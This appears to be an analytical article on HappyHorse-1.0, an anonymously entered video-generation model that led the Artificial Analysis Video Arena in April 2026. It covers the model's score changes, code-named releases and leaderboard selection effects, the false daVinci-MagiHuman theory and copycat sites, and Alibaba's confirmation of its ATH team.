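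Several writers warned that the early scores could swing, and Dora wrote that a model with a small sample on its second day might settle lower as votes came in. HappyHorse's silent text-to-video score instead rose 32 points between 8 and 11 April, from 1355 ±11 to 1387 ±7. The later score includes all the earlier votes, so chance alone should rarely have moved it by more than about 8 or 9 points.

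HappyHorse-1.0's score was 1355 after its first 5,062 votes and 1387 after another 8,466. If a score is treated as an average over all of a model's votes, the later votes would have had to average about 1406, roughly 50 points more than the earlier ones.

HappyHorse's score may have risen because its opponents changed. If it beat weak models even more often than its score predicted, facing more of them would have raised the score. Artificial Analysis could also have added prompts that happened to suit HappyHorse, or replaced some of its clips.

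The voters may have changed too. By 8 April the model was being widely discussed on social media, and if members of the public were casting the votes, many of the new voters had probably come because of HappyHorse. Some would have seen the labelled sample clips and could have recognised them in the arena, so their votes would not have been blind. The scores in the four categories only weakly support this idea. Between 8 April and about 11 April, HappyHorse gained 54 points in silent text-to-video, 31 in text-to-video with sound and 22 in silent image-to-video, but only 2 in image-to-video with sound. Enthusiastic new voters should have raised all four scores noticeably, unless few of them voted in the last category. Artificial Analysis hasn't published the individual votes, which would help to settle the question.

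The silent text-to-video score had fallen to 1381 by 13 April. By June, Artificial Analysis listed it at 1357, the same score Wallstreetcn had printed on 8 April.

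## Why a developer enters a model under a code name

In HappyHorse's first days, the leaderboard showed how well the model was doing but not who had made it. Artificial Analysis must have dealt with someone who could give it access to the model, but it is unclear whether the company knew it was dealing with Alibaba.

### How an unreleased model gets onto a leaderboard

The developer first gives the testing company access to an endpoint, an internet address that accepts a prompt and returns a finished clip. The model stays on the developer's servers. The developer also chooses a display name, which doesn't have to include the company's name. The tester sends its prompts to the endpoint, stores the clips and pairs them with clips from other models for voters to compare. Once the model has enough votes, the tester adds it to the public table under the display name. The developer chooses when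 to announce that the model is its own, and the tester then updates the entry.

Under its current rules, Artificial Analysis tests only endpoints that "are, or will be, publicly available", which excludes demos and private deployments. The words "will be" allow for a model like HappyHorse, which was still in closed beta testing on 10 April, with an API expected soon, according to Caixin.

Arena.AI, by contrast, lets unreleased language models take part in comparisons but normally keeps their scores off its public leaderboard. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the result privately to the developer and removes the model. It publishes a score only if the public can already use the model or the developer has publicly promised to release it within two weeks. HappyHorse probably couldn't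 have topped a leaderboard run under these rules, because a model whose maker nobody knew could hardly have met either condition.

### What a code name hides, and from whom

A code name hides a model's developer from people who read the Video Arena's results, such as journalists, customers and rival companies. Voting is blind with or without one, so Alibaba didn't need a code name to keep its reputation from influencing votes.

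A code name matters more on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to language models from many companies. Its users pick a model by name from a list, so they normally know which company's model they are judging. Several of the best-known code-named models of 2026 appeared there.

### Other code-named models

In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) counted 20 anonymous releases by nine companies in 2025 and 2026. The table shows four of the better-known cases beside HappyHorse.

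| Code name | Where | First seen | Revealed | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Thunder, or David | Video Arena | by 30 November 2025 | 1 December 2025 | Runway's Gen-4.5 |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter | 6 February 2026 | later in February | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter | 11 March 2026 | 18 March | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | Video Arena | 7 April 2026 | 10 April | Alibaba's model |
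| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter | 20 August 2026 | 26 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash |

The closest precedent for HappyHorse is Gen-4.5, a video model from the startup Runway. When Runway announced it on 1 December 2025, the company said it was the model previously known as "Whisper Thunder (aka) David" (ForkLog, *Runway's New Video Model Surpasses Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro*, 2025). Gen-4.5 had led the Video Arena's text-to-video ranking the day before, with 1247 points to 1226 for Google's Veo 3 (The Decoder, 2025), so Runway could announce the model and its first place together. HappyHorse's lead on its second day was three to four times as large as Gen-4.5's.

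The language model Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, free and with no named developer, according to *GLM-5*, a post on the developer site Hugging Face. Kilo, a coding-tool company, offered the model to its users but told them it couldn't name the lab. By 10 February, a source in Taibo's *Insiders* (2026) had identified it as the next model from Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu. Z.ai confirmed this later that month, and Kilo announced it in *The Secret is Out*. When HappyHorse appeared two months later, Dora called Pony Alpha the clearest precedent.

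Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March. Many people took it for the long-awaited V4 model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, until the electronics company Xiaomi claimed it a week later as an "early internal test build" of MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. The guess had some basis, since the head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek.

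Outsiders identified Ox Alpha's maker from technical evidence before the company confirmed it. About 300 attempts to make the model identify itself had failed, so Xi compared how it split text into tokens, the units that language models read. Xi sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and to models that might be related to it, and recorded how many tokens each API reported. Ox Alpha's count was always 75 higher than the counts for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, however long the text. All three models probably split text the same way, with a hidden instruction of fixed length added before every Ox Alpha prompt. For three unrelated models, the difference was also constant or nearly constant on short prompts, but it varied on longer ones.

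Outsiders couldn't run a comparable test on HappyHorse in April because it had no public API.

### The possible motives

Z.ai released GLM-5 anonymously on OpenRouter as Pony Alpha. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, states that removing the brand produced unbiased feedback and let the model "transcend geopolitical biases". That reason makes sense on OpenRouter, but many users identified the model anyway. By Z.ai's preliminary count, 45% correctly guessed GLM-5, while 25% guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok. The motive is weaker in the Video Arena, where votes are already blind.

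A code name also lets a developer withdraw a model that does badly without the company's own name ever appearing beside a poor score. This could well have appealed to Alibaba, whose Wan models had peaked about 20 places below the top. This motive is hard to test because a company has no reason to announce that it withdrew a weak model, so the known cases are mostly successes. One of the models in Xi's count had gone unclaimed for more than eight months, but that doesn't mean it had failed.

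Publicity is a better-supported motive. heise online's *Happy Horse* described such "Mystery Models" as a common pattern, and suggested that Chinese developers in particular hoped to get more attention this way than from an ordinary launch. Hunter Alpha passed one trillion tokens of use, according to TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*. Ox Alpha reached twice DeepSeek's usage while still anonymous, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. However, both models were free, which would have attracted many users anyway. Taibo also reported that Z.ai's share price hit a new high on 10 February, before the company had claimed Pony Alpha, but one day's share price is weak evidence.

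HappyHorse had no free API to attract users, so the attention it got came mainly from its rank and from speculation about who made it. The effects of the two can't be separated. A first place under Alibaba's name would also have made news, though probably without three days of speculation.

Developers also get usage data from an anonymous release on OpenRouter. OpenRouter warns on its *Hunter Alpha* page that the provider logs all prompts and answers and may use them to improve the model, and Kilo gave its users the same warning about Pony Alpha. A free anonymous release therefore lets a developer test a model on a large scale with real customers. The Video Arena provides less of this data because Artificial Analysis chooses the prompts, but a developer still learns before launch how its model compares with every major competitor.

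### Entering several versions and claiming the best

Code names also let a developer enter several versions of a model and claim only the one that ranks highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies were doing this on Chatbot Arena, the text leaderboard that later became part of Arena.AI. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

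"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find hidden entries, it also uses a sample of comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025. The paper counts 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 when its entries in a separate ranking for models that read images are included. The paper found no private versions from academic labs.

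Choosing the best result raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true strength plus a random error, and the highest of several scores usually has a positive error. In symbols, E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k], where s₁ to s_N are the measured scores of N versions and s_k is any one of them.

*Happy Horse 1.0* shows an interval of ±11 points around the model's score on 8 April, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.6. Suppose a developer enters five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300, and each score has that same error. A typical set of results would be 1293, 1297, 1300, 1303 and 1307. If the developer publishes only the highest, it gains 7 points from luck. The gain grows slowly with the number of copies and doubles if the intervals are twice as wide.

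| Identical copies entered | Average gain with ±11 (about 5,000 votes each) | Average gain with ±22 (about 1,000 votes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 |
| 27 | 11 | 22 |

The gain is larger when the versions differ in true strength, but most of it then reflects a better model. If the true strengths of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score will be about 32 points above the average version. Roughly 30 of those points come from higher true strength, and only 2 from luck.

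Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between measured scores, and the second only about 27. The simulated gain depends almost entirely on how much the versions vary, which the researchers had to assume.

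They also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is noise, well within the combined margin of about ±30, while the 38-point gap between the different versions is slightly outside its margin of about ±34. Two pairs are too few to estimate a typical gain, but the identical copies show that luck alone can move a model several places when scores are close.

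### The operators' reply and the later rules

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also objected that the simulated 100-point gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The method behind the table above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck.

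The Decoder reported that LMArena regards any larger gain as real improvement, and that its team defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version people like best. That defence is partly fair, but a company with 27 attempts will still tend to beat an equally capable rival that enters once. The public may also not get the version voters liked best. In April 2025, shortly before the study came out, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

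Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently, setting a public limit on private versions (three at a time, for example), treating open and proprietary models equally when removing old entries, sampling models more fairly, and listing all removed models. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, but only if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel.

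Arena's April 2026 policy labels the score of any anonymously tested model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer that wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but it didn't adopt the two recommendations that would have restricted private testing most. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before the voting finishes.

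### Whether selection could explain HappyHorse's lead

There is no public evidence that Alibaba tested other versions of HappyHorse in the Video Arena. Dora found the model under only one name, HappyHorse-1.0, in both the text-to-video and image-to-video rankings. Other versions could still have had unrelated names or been withdrawn before reaching the public table. Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to publish a rule on code names or on how many versions a developer may test privately. It reserves the right to decide how many variants of one model it lists, but this doesn't limit how many a developer can test.

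Lucky votes couldn't have produced HappyHorse's lead in silent text-to-video. On 8 April it was 60 to 82 points ahead of Seedance 2.0, depending on when the scores were copied. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would have added only about 11 points. A score that depended heavily on lucky early votes should also have fallen as new votes came in, but HappyHorse's rose by at least 32 points over the next three days. In the categories with sound, where HappyHorse was never more than 14 points from Seedance in April, luck of this size could have decided which model was first.

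But new votes don't remove every kind of luck. People on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so each new vote usually involves new answers. The Video Arena seems to reuse stored clips, so a version with a lucky set of clips would keep its advantage. If the April test had hundreds of prompts, as the current one does, the effect would probably be several points rather than dozens. Alibaba could have gained more by choosing among versions that differed in quality, but then voters really would have preferred the version it entered.

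## The search for the maker

Outsiders couldn't run HappyHorse, so they looked for clues to its developer in the model's name, in websites that used the name, and in what insiders told reporters. These clues could be checked once Alibaba announced on 10 April that it was the developer. Most of the technical evidence almost certainly described a different model, while the rumours and anonymous sources were much more accurate.

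### The horse and the language list

The name suggested a Chinese developer, because 2026 is the Year of the Horse in the Chinese calendar. *Ma*, the Chinese word for horse, is also the surname of Jack Ma, a founder of Alibaba, and Pony Ma, a founder of the internet company Tencent. The name might have been a pun on either man's surname, or not a pun at all. Two months earlier, another company, Z.ai, had called its own anonymous model Pony Alpha.

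Another clue came from a website that many people took for the model's own, which listed Mandarin and Cantonese ahead of English among its supported languages. In a dev.to post, *HappyHorse and the Hard Demand for Text-to-Video Privatization*, guanjiawei wrote that this detail had quickly revealed the model's origin. Dora described similar reasoning on X, where people also thought the timing resembled earlier anonymous releases from Chinese labs.

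Even a genuine list could only have suggested a Chinese company, which was already the best guess because Chinese models dominated the ranking.

### Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Wan 2.7

People suspected Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Tencent matched the pun. Xiaomi had said less than three weeks earlier that it made Hunter Alpha, which it had released anonymously. DeepSeek was best known for language models, and many people had wrongly guessed that it made Hunter Alpha. None of this was evidence about who made HappyHorse.

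Many investors correctly guessed that Alibaba had made the model. Ding reported that their guesses helped to push the company's shares up by as much as 8% on Wednesday 8 April. The rise added little evidence that Alibaba was the maker, because most traders were presumably working from the same public clues as everyone else. Alibaba also gave investors other news to react to that day by upgrading Tongyi Lab, home of the Wan video models, to a full business unit in an internal letter, according to Wallstreetcn's *More Cards After HappyHorse?* (2026).

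A more specific version of the Alibaba theory was that HappyHorse was Wan 2.7, the next model in the Wan line, under a false name. Dora thought this was possible but unproven. One objection was that the design described on the supposed HappyHorse site didn't look like Wan's. That objection no longer applied once the site turned out to have no connection with Alibaba.

The timing of Wan 2.7's release was a better reason to doubt that it was HappyHorse. As guanjiawei pointed out, Alibaba released Wan 2.7 under its own name at about the same time, so it had little need to test the same model anonymously. HappyHorse did come from Alibaba, but it was a different model. Alibaba Cloud later documented the two in separate manuals, which *DualCast* (2026), a research paper on generating product videos, cites.

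### The daVinci-MagiHuman theory

The most detailed theory held that HappyHorse was daVinci-MagiHuman, or a version of it, rather than an Alibaba model. This open model came from the Chinese startup Sand.ai and a research group called SII-GAIR. *Speed by Simplicity* (Chern, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

SkyReels V4 has separate branches for picture and sound, while daVinci-MagiHuman has a single Transformer with 15 billion parameters in 40 layers. It puts text, video, audio and, if the user supplies one, a reference image into one sequence of tokens. Self-attention lets each token draw on any other, so a moving mouth and the matching syllable can influence each other directly. The first four and last four layers keep some separate parameters for each type of token, because text, pictures and sound are very different as raw data. The 32 layers in between share their main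 parameters across all three.

Most diffusion models receive the clip's noise level as an input, but daVinci-MagiHuman has to infer it from the clip itself.

The team also sped up the model through distillation, training a faster model to reproduce the output of a slower one. The distilled version needs only eight denoising steps. It also doesn't use classifier-free guidance, a common technique in which the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference. Skipping it saves a prediction at every step.

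The distilled model always starts with a 256p clip. For larger sizes, another model enlarges the compressed clip, adds fresh noise and removes it in five more steps. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, a five-second clip takes 2.0 seconds at 256p and 38.4 seconds at 1080p. The distilled model takes 1.6 of those 38.4 seconds, the enlargement 31.0 and the final decoding 5.8.

Chern and colleagues compared the model with two other open generators. Automatic graders scored the picture, and speech-recognition software transcribed the speech. The researchers then calculated the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in the transcript as a share of the words the model was supposed to speak. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they counted characters instead of words.

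| Measure | daVinci-MagiHuman | LTX 2.3 | Ovi 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 4.80 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Text alignment | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Physical consistency | 4.52 | 4.56 | 4.41 |
| Word error rate | 14.60% | 19.23% | 40.45% |

Vigo Zhao compared the daVinci-MagiHuman column with the test results then circulating for HappyHorse and found that all four figures matched. The paper confirms the figures. guanjiawei added that the published descriptions of the two models also matched closely, and called the inference that Sand.ai made HappyHorse the most convincing so far, though unconfirmed. According to guanjiawei, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr also pointed to Sand.ai.

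### What the matching figures could prove

The match can't have been a coincidence. Between the lowest and highest scores in the table, there are 8 possible values for visual quality, 9 for text alignment, 16 for physical consistency and 2,586 for word error rate. If an unrelated model were equally likely to get any of these values, it would match all four scores about once in three million tries. Real scores are not spread so evenly, but the conclusion would hold even if a chance match were much more likely than this.

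The other claims about HappyHorse match too. The middle column below combines what Dora found on the supposed HappyHorse sites on 8 April with a press release for one of those sites, published by Barchart (2026).

| Feature | Claimed for HappyHorse | daVinci-MagiHuman |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| Layers | 40, with the middle 32 shared | 40, with the middle 32 shared |
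| Denoising steps | 8, without classifier-free guidance | 8, without classifier-free guidance |
| Time for a 5-second clip at 256p | about 2 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Time for a 1080p clip | about 38 seconds | 38.4 seconds |
| Languages, in order | Mandarin, Cantonese, English, Japanese, Korean, German, French | the same |

Someone had clearly copied one description from the other. The models may have been the same, or the people behind the HappyHorse sites may have needed technical details and taken them from a public project.

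Copying is a much better explanation. On 10 April, a HappyHorse account on the Chinese social network Weibo wrote that the "official websites" in circulation were not genuine, according to AIToolsConductor's *HappyHorse 1.0* (2026). Alibaba also said the model had no official website, TechNode reported in *Alibaba confirms HappyHorse belongs to its ATH unit* (2026). The figures Zhao matched therefore did not come from an official site and had no known connection with the model in the Video Arena.

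The sites' wording also suggests copying. The project page for *daVinci-MagiHuman* offers a "base model, distilled model, super-resolution model, and inference code". Dora found the same four items in the same order on one of the HappyHorse sites, which listed them all as available, but the download links there only said "coming soon". Sand.ai had already released its model and could have supplied working links, so the site's text was probably copied by someone who didn't have the model.

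The identical scores don't support the theory that HappyHorse was an upgraded version of daVinci-MagiHuman. An improved model should have scored differently. Even retesting the same model would probably change the last digit of some scores, because a video generator starts from random noise. The match fits best with somebody copying one set of results.

This also explains why Mandarin and Cantonese came first in the language list. Sand.ai and SII-GAIR list the languages in that order for their own model. guanjiawei inferred from the list that HappyHorse was Chinese, which was correct, but the list probably did not describe HappyHorse.

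There was also little evidence that daVinci-MagiHuman could have reached first place. In the paper's human test, ten raters preferred it to LTX 2.3 in 60.9% of comparisons and to Ovi 1.1 in 80.0%, with some ties. Both of those are open models, and the team didn't compare daVinci-MagiHuman with Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 or any of the other models that HappyHorse beat.

Neither Alibaba nor Sand.ai appears to have commented directly on the theory. The nearest thing to a denial is Alibaba's description of HappyHorse as independently developed, which Wallstreetcn reported on 10 April. That description doesn't rule out borrowing ideas or components from an open project, as AI companies often do. daVinci-MagiHuman itself uses the video encoder from Alibaba's Wan 2.2. So even a real technical resemblance would have been weak evidence about who built HappyHorse.

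### The 15-billion-parameter claim

The claim that HappyHorse has 15 billion parameters has spread widely, but Alibaba doesn't appear to have published that figure. On 8 April, Dora found it only on happy-horse.art, which looked like a secondary marketing site. The Barchart press release repeated it. Another press release, Happy Horse AI's *Happy Horse 1.0 Tops Artificial Analysis Video Arena as Anonymous 15B Model* (2026), put it in the headline, although the operators of that site said they had no connection with the model's developers and were collecting public information.

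*Happy Horse 1.0 Deep Dive*, an article on another unofficial site, gives the same figure, along with 40 layers and eight steps. It attributes these details to community notes, suspected leaks and project landing pages, and calls them "credible but not officially confirmed". They were less credible than they looked, because the notes and landing pages could easily have copied from one another. Repetition across websites adds no evidence if they all took the number from the daVinci-MagiHuman paper.

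People were already using the 15-billion-parameter figure to plan. guanjiawei calculated that a model that size would need about 30 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 15 at one byte, and could run on a single gaming graphics card, but added that a larger model might need several cards or a cluster. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to daVinci-MagiHuman.

The same problem affects most early technical descriptions of HappyHorse, including the claims about a single Transformer and eight-step generation. Some of these claims may be true, but the arena results can't show which, because voters judge only the finished clips.

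### What insiders said

On 8 April, a user on X wrote that the model came from Alibaba's Taotian Group, which runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. This was the first report to name the right part of Alibaba, though readers couldn't tell whether it was inside knowledge or a guess. It was much more specific than anything people could have worked out from the model's name, and it was nearly right. Wallstreetcn later reported that the team had been Taobao and Tmall's Future Living Lab until Alibaba moved it to the Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), a business group set up in March.

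The technology news site The Information provided stronger evidence in a story that Techmeme's *Sources* credits to Juro Osawa. Two people with knowledge of Alibaba's involvement said the company had released HappyHorse anonymously, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Alibaba Anonymously Launches New AI Video Model*. One of them added that Alibaba's cloud unit was preparing to offer the model to business customers. Alibaba had not yet publicly claimed the model.

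The story was out before the US stock market opened on Thursday 9 April, since Stocktwits' *Alibaba Debuts AI Video Model That Tops Rankings And Challenges ByteDance* (2026) cites it alongside a 0.3% fall in Alibaba's shares in early trading that morning. Investors may have already priced in the guess the day before, or they may not have thought the model was worth much to a company of Alibaba's size.

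Readers still had to trust sources they couldn't identify, but a reporter normally knows who the sources are and can judge whether they are in a position to know. Nobody could do that with the post on X. People could also check the detail about cloud customers later, and Alibaba Cloud did publish a HappyHorse manual for developers.

heise online and Stocktwits both repeated The Information's story, but they had no separate sources of their own. Three articles naming Alibaba still came down to the same two people.

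Some independent support came on the morning of 10 April, when sources told Yicai Global (2026) that the model "might be from Alibaba" and that Zhang Di, a former vice-president of Kling's maker, Kuaishou, led the project. Alibaba confirmed to Yicai later that day that it owned the model. Wallstreetcn's sources also named Alibaba but said another executive, Zheng Bo, led the team.

### The copycat websites

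While outsiders were trying to identify the model, other people were making money from its name. guanjiawei found that happyhorse.io and happyhorse.com were already charging for image, music and video generation. According to guanjiawei, both sites ran LTX, the open video model from Lightricks, and neither seemed to run HappyHorse.

Several accounts with names such as HappyHorseOrg also appeared on Hugging Face. They looked official, but guanjiawei noticed that all dated from 9 April, after the model had reached first place. Some had descriptions of an open-source, first-placed model, but none contained the model itself.

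The anonymous page *Fake HappyHorse Websites* (2026), last updated on 15 April, lists six more sites. It reports that five charged money and the sixth sent visitors to an unrelated video service. One site required people to sign in with a Google account before trying anything, and another ran a "Black Friday" sale in April. The list warrants some caution because it was itself published on an unofficial HappyHorse site. It also wrongly claims that fake sites never mentioned ATH or Zhang Di. The Barchart press release promoting happyhorses.io, one of the six listed sites, mentions both.

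That press release illustrates why the copycats were convincing. It reads like a careful investigation, separating confirmed facts from speculation and warning that nobody has tested the technical claims and that early Elo scores are unstable. Some of this caution seems to be taken directly from Dora's article of 8 April. Both texts say of HappyHorse's future scores that "the direction of that shift is unknown", and both quote the same vote count for Seedance. The release then warns readers about unrelated sites using the HappyHorse name and presents its own client as the genuine one.

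The release also named the Future Life Laboratory, another translation of the Future Living Lab, as the team behind the model. This was essentially correct, but it was a poor reason to trust the rest of the release, because anyone could have found the rumour on X and combined it with specifications copied from Sand.ai.

Established publications had trouble too. heise online directed readers to "the Happy Horse website", called HappyHorse an open-source model and repeated the list of seven languages. The same article identified the maker correctly, because that part came from The Information.

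*happy horse*, a marketing page for ByteDance's video editor CapCut, told users that an official release of HappyHorse included downloads of the base, distilled and super-resolution models. These were the parts Sand.ai had released for daVinci-MagiHuman. ByteDance was therefore helping to spread a false description of the model that had just displaced its own.

### The wrong addresses in research papers

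Some of the confusion persisted in research papers. In May, *MechVerse* (Jain, Patel et al., 2026) tested 14 video models on the movement of gears, hinges and other mechanical parts. It cited happyhorse.app for HappyHorse, another of the six sites on the April list of fakes. In August, *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (Xiao, Dai et al., 2026) correctly credited the model to the "Alibaba ATH Team" but cited happy-horse.ai. In September, *OmniVBench* (2026) cited happyhorse.com, one of the addresses where guanjiawei had found LTX running in April. It is unclear who owned that address by September.

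Other researchers used better sources. DualCast and *OmniXRef* (2026), a paper on video editing, cite Alibaba Cloud's documentation. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), a paper on automatic video grading, classifies HappyHorse as closed-source, contrary to claims on the copycat sites since April.

The wrong address in MechVerse's bibliography could matter more than such mistakes usually do, because Jain and colleagues generated clips and scored them. Their human evaluators gave HappyHorse 2.89 out of 5, just behind the open model HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 2.91. The citation doesn't establish where the clips came from, and the team may well have used a legitimate service. But if they used happyhorse.app and it was running another model, as guanjiawei had found on similar sites, the 2.89 is that model's score.

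## Alibaba's confirmation and the team behind the model

On Friday 10 April, a new X account called HappyHorseATH announced that the model was "still in the stable". ForkLog's *Alibaba’s Happy Horse Tops Video Generator Rankings* (2026) reproduces the post, in which the account said that HappyHorse belonged to "Alibaba's ATH AI Innovation Unit" and had no official website yet.

The post alone was weak evidence, because the account had no history and other people had already set up accounts and websites in HappyHorse's name. But Alibaba then told CNBC that the statement was genuine, according to Invezz's *What is the HappyHorse AI model everyone is talking about?* (2026), and gave similar information to Bloomberg, Yicai and Caixin.

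The leaderboard had not named a company on 8 April, so readers had to take Alibaba's word that the model was its own. A false claim would have been very risky, since the real developer could have exposed it at once. The Information's sources had also named Alibaba before the company commented publicly.

### What Alibaba confirmed

Alibaba confirmed the main facts about the model's ownership and status, but most of what reporters learned about its team came from unnamed sources.

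| Claim | Source on or about 10 April |
|---|---|
| HappyHorse is Alibaba's model | Alibaba |
| The innovation unit of ATH developed it | Alibaba |
| It was still in testing | Alibaba |
| An API would follow | Alibaba |
| It had no official website | Alibaba and the X account |
| Zheng Bo's team built it | Unnamed sources, and ATH according to one report |
| Zhang Di led the project | Unnamed sources |
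| The team was formerly the Future Living Lab | Wallstreetcn, which gave no source |

Ding at Bloomberg described the testing as "beta", Lv and Chen at Yicai as "internal", and Caixin as "closed beta". All three terms probably translate the Chinese word *neice*, which can mean a test among staff or one with invited outsiders, so it is unclear whether any customers had used the model by then.

The spokesperson told Ding only that the API would come "in the near future". Machine Heart's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Generation Leaderboard* gave a date of around 30 April.

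Alibaba also told Lv and Chen that the innovation unit was exploring new ways for people to interact with AI, and that video generation was one part of this work. Wallstreetcn reported that the same team would soon launch a different multimodal model, one that handles several kinds of material, such as text, pictures and sound. That model was probably HappyOyster, which generates a virtual world that users can explore and change. DoNews' Chinese business column *错过”独立上市后，张迪要在阿里造个可灵plus？* (2026) says the team launched it about a month after HappyHorse.

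The evidence for Zheng Bo's role was stronger than that for Zhang Di's. Wallstreetcn first attributes the claim about Zheng to "informed sources", but later in the same article reports that Alibaba described HappyHorse as one of several models from Zheng's team. Machine Heart also writes that ATH confirmed this. Alibaba therefore probably named Zheng's team to Chinese reporters, although English-language reports of its statements mention only the innovation unit. The only evidence for Zhang's role came from the sources who had spoken to Yicai that morning.

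### A business group three weeks old

Alibaba had announced ATH, short for Alibaba Token Hub, on 16 March. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, took direct charge of the group, with a mandate to coordinate the company's AI businesses, according to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China's Alibaba Sets Up New Token Group to Revamp AI Business*, described ATH's purpose as creating, distributing and applying tokens. Wu expected AI agents to do a growing share of digital work, which would increase demand for tokens.

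ATH brought together five units. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* summarises what each one does, based on Alibaba's press release.

| Unit | Work |
|---|---|
| Tongyi Laboratory | Multimodal foundation models |
| MaaS ("model as a service") | Technical infrastructure for AI |
| Qwen | A personal AI assistant |
| Wukong | An AI work platform for businesses |
| AI Innovation | New AI applications |

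HappyHorse came from AI Innovation rather than Tongyi, which made Alibaba's existing video generator, Wan.

Wallstreetcn reported that Alibaba had moved the Future Living Lab into AI Innovation during its latest reorganisation. The lab had previously belonged to Taotian, Alibaba's shopping group. The date of the move is uncertain. *The person who created Ke Ling has returned to Alibaba* (字母榜精选, 2026), a column on the website of the brokerage Futu, still described the lab as Taotian's on 13 April.

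ATH was only 22 days old when HappyHorse appeared in the Video Arena, so most of the work on the model must have happened before Alibaba created the group.

That makes HappyHorse poor evidence that the reorganisation was working. Lin Junyang, the head of Alibaba's Qwen language models, resigned on 4 March, and several colleagues left or changed jobs. HappyHorse came from a different team, so Lin's departure may have had little effect on it, but Wallstreetcn saw the model as a sign that Alibaba could cope with losing important people.

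Wu made further changes on 8 April, the day HappyHorse's first place became news in China. He raised Tongyi from a laboratory to a business unit under Zhou Jingren. He also set up a technology committee with himself, Zhou, group chief technology officer Wu Zeming and Alibaba Cloud's new chief technology officer, Li Feifei, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). Wallstreetcn doubted that the timing was a coincidence, but it could easily have been, because Alibaba couldn't fully control when HappyHorse would have enough votes to be listed or whether it would be first.

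### Zheng Bo and Zhang Di

Zhang led the HappyHorse project and reported to Zheng, who oversaw the lab, according to *阿里多模态「一门三杰」*, a December profile by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Some early reports named Zheng as the team's leader and others named Zhang, and both are consistent with this arrangement.

Zheng had spent most of his time at Alibaba working on shopping and advertising. He joined in 2017 and ran the algorithms for Taobao's search and recommendations. He later became chief technology officer of Alimama, Alibaba's advertising business, and head of algorithm technology for Taotian. Wallstreetcn noted that people who followed Alibaba's AI work knew his name but did not associate him with training models.

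Zhang had already led the technical work on Kling, one of HappyHorse's main competitors. He studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, joined Alibaba in 2010 and worked on Alimama's advertising systems. In 2020 he followed a senior colleague, Gai Kun, to the short-video company Kuaishou.

| Date | Zhang Di's position |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Joins Alibaba |
| 2020 | Moves to Kuaishou, at first to work on recommendation algorithms |
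| Early 2023 | Takes charge of Kuaishou's large-model and multimedia technology team |
| 2024 | Leads the technical development of Kling |
| April 2025 | Heads the technology department of Kuaishou's new Kling division |
| August 2025 | Gives up that post, which Gai takes over |
| Autumn 2025 | Spends less than three months at the video site Bilibili |
| November 2025 | Returns to Alibaba |

Most of these details come from Leiphone, which relies partly on unnamed insiders. Kuaishou's own *快手大模型首次集体亮相 用AI重塑内容与商业生态* (2024) supports one of the details, naming Zhang in July 2024 as a vice-president and the head of its large-model team.

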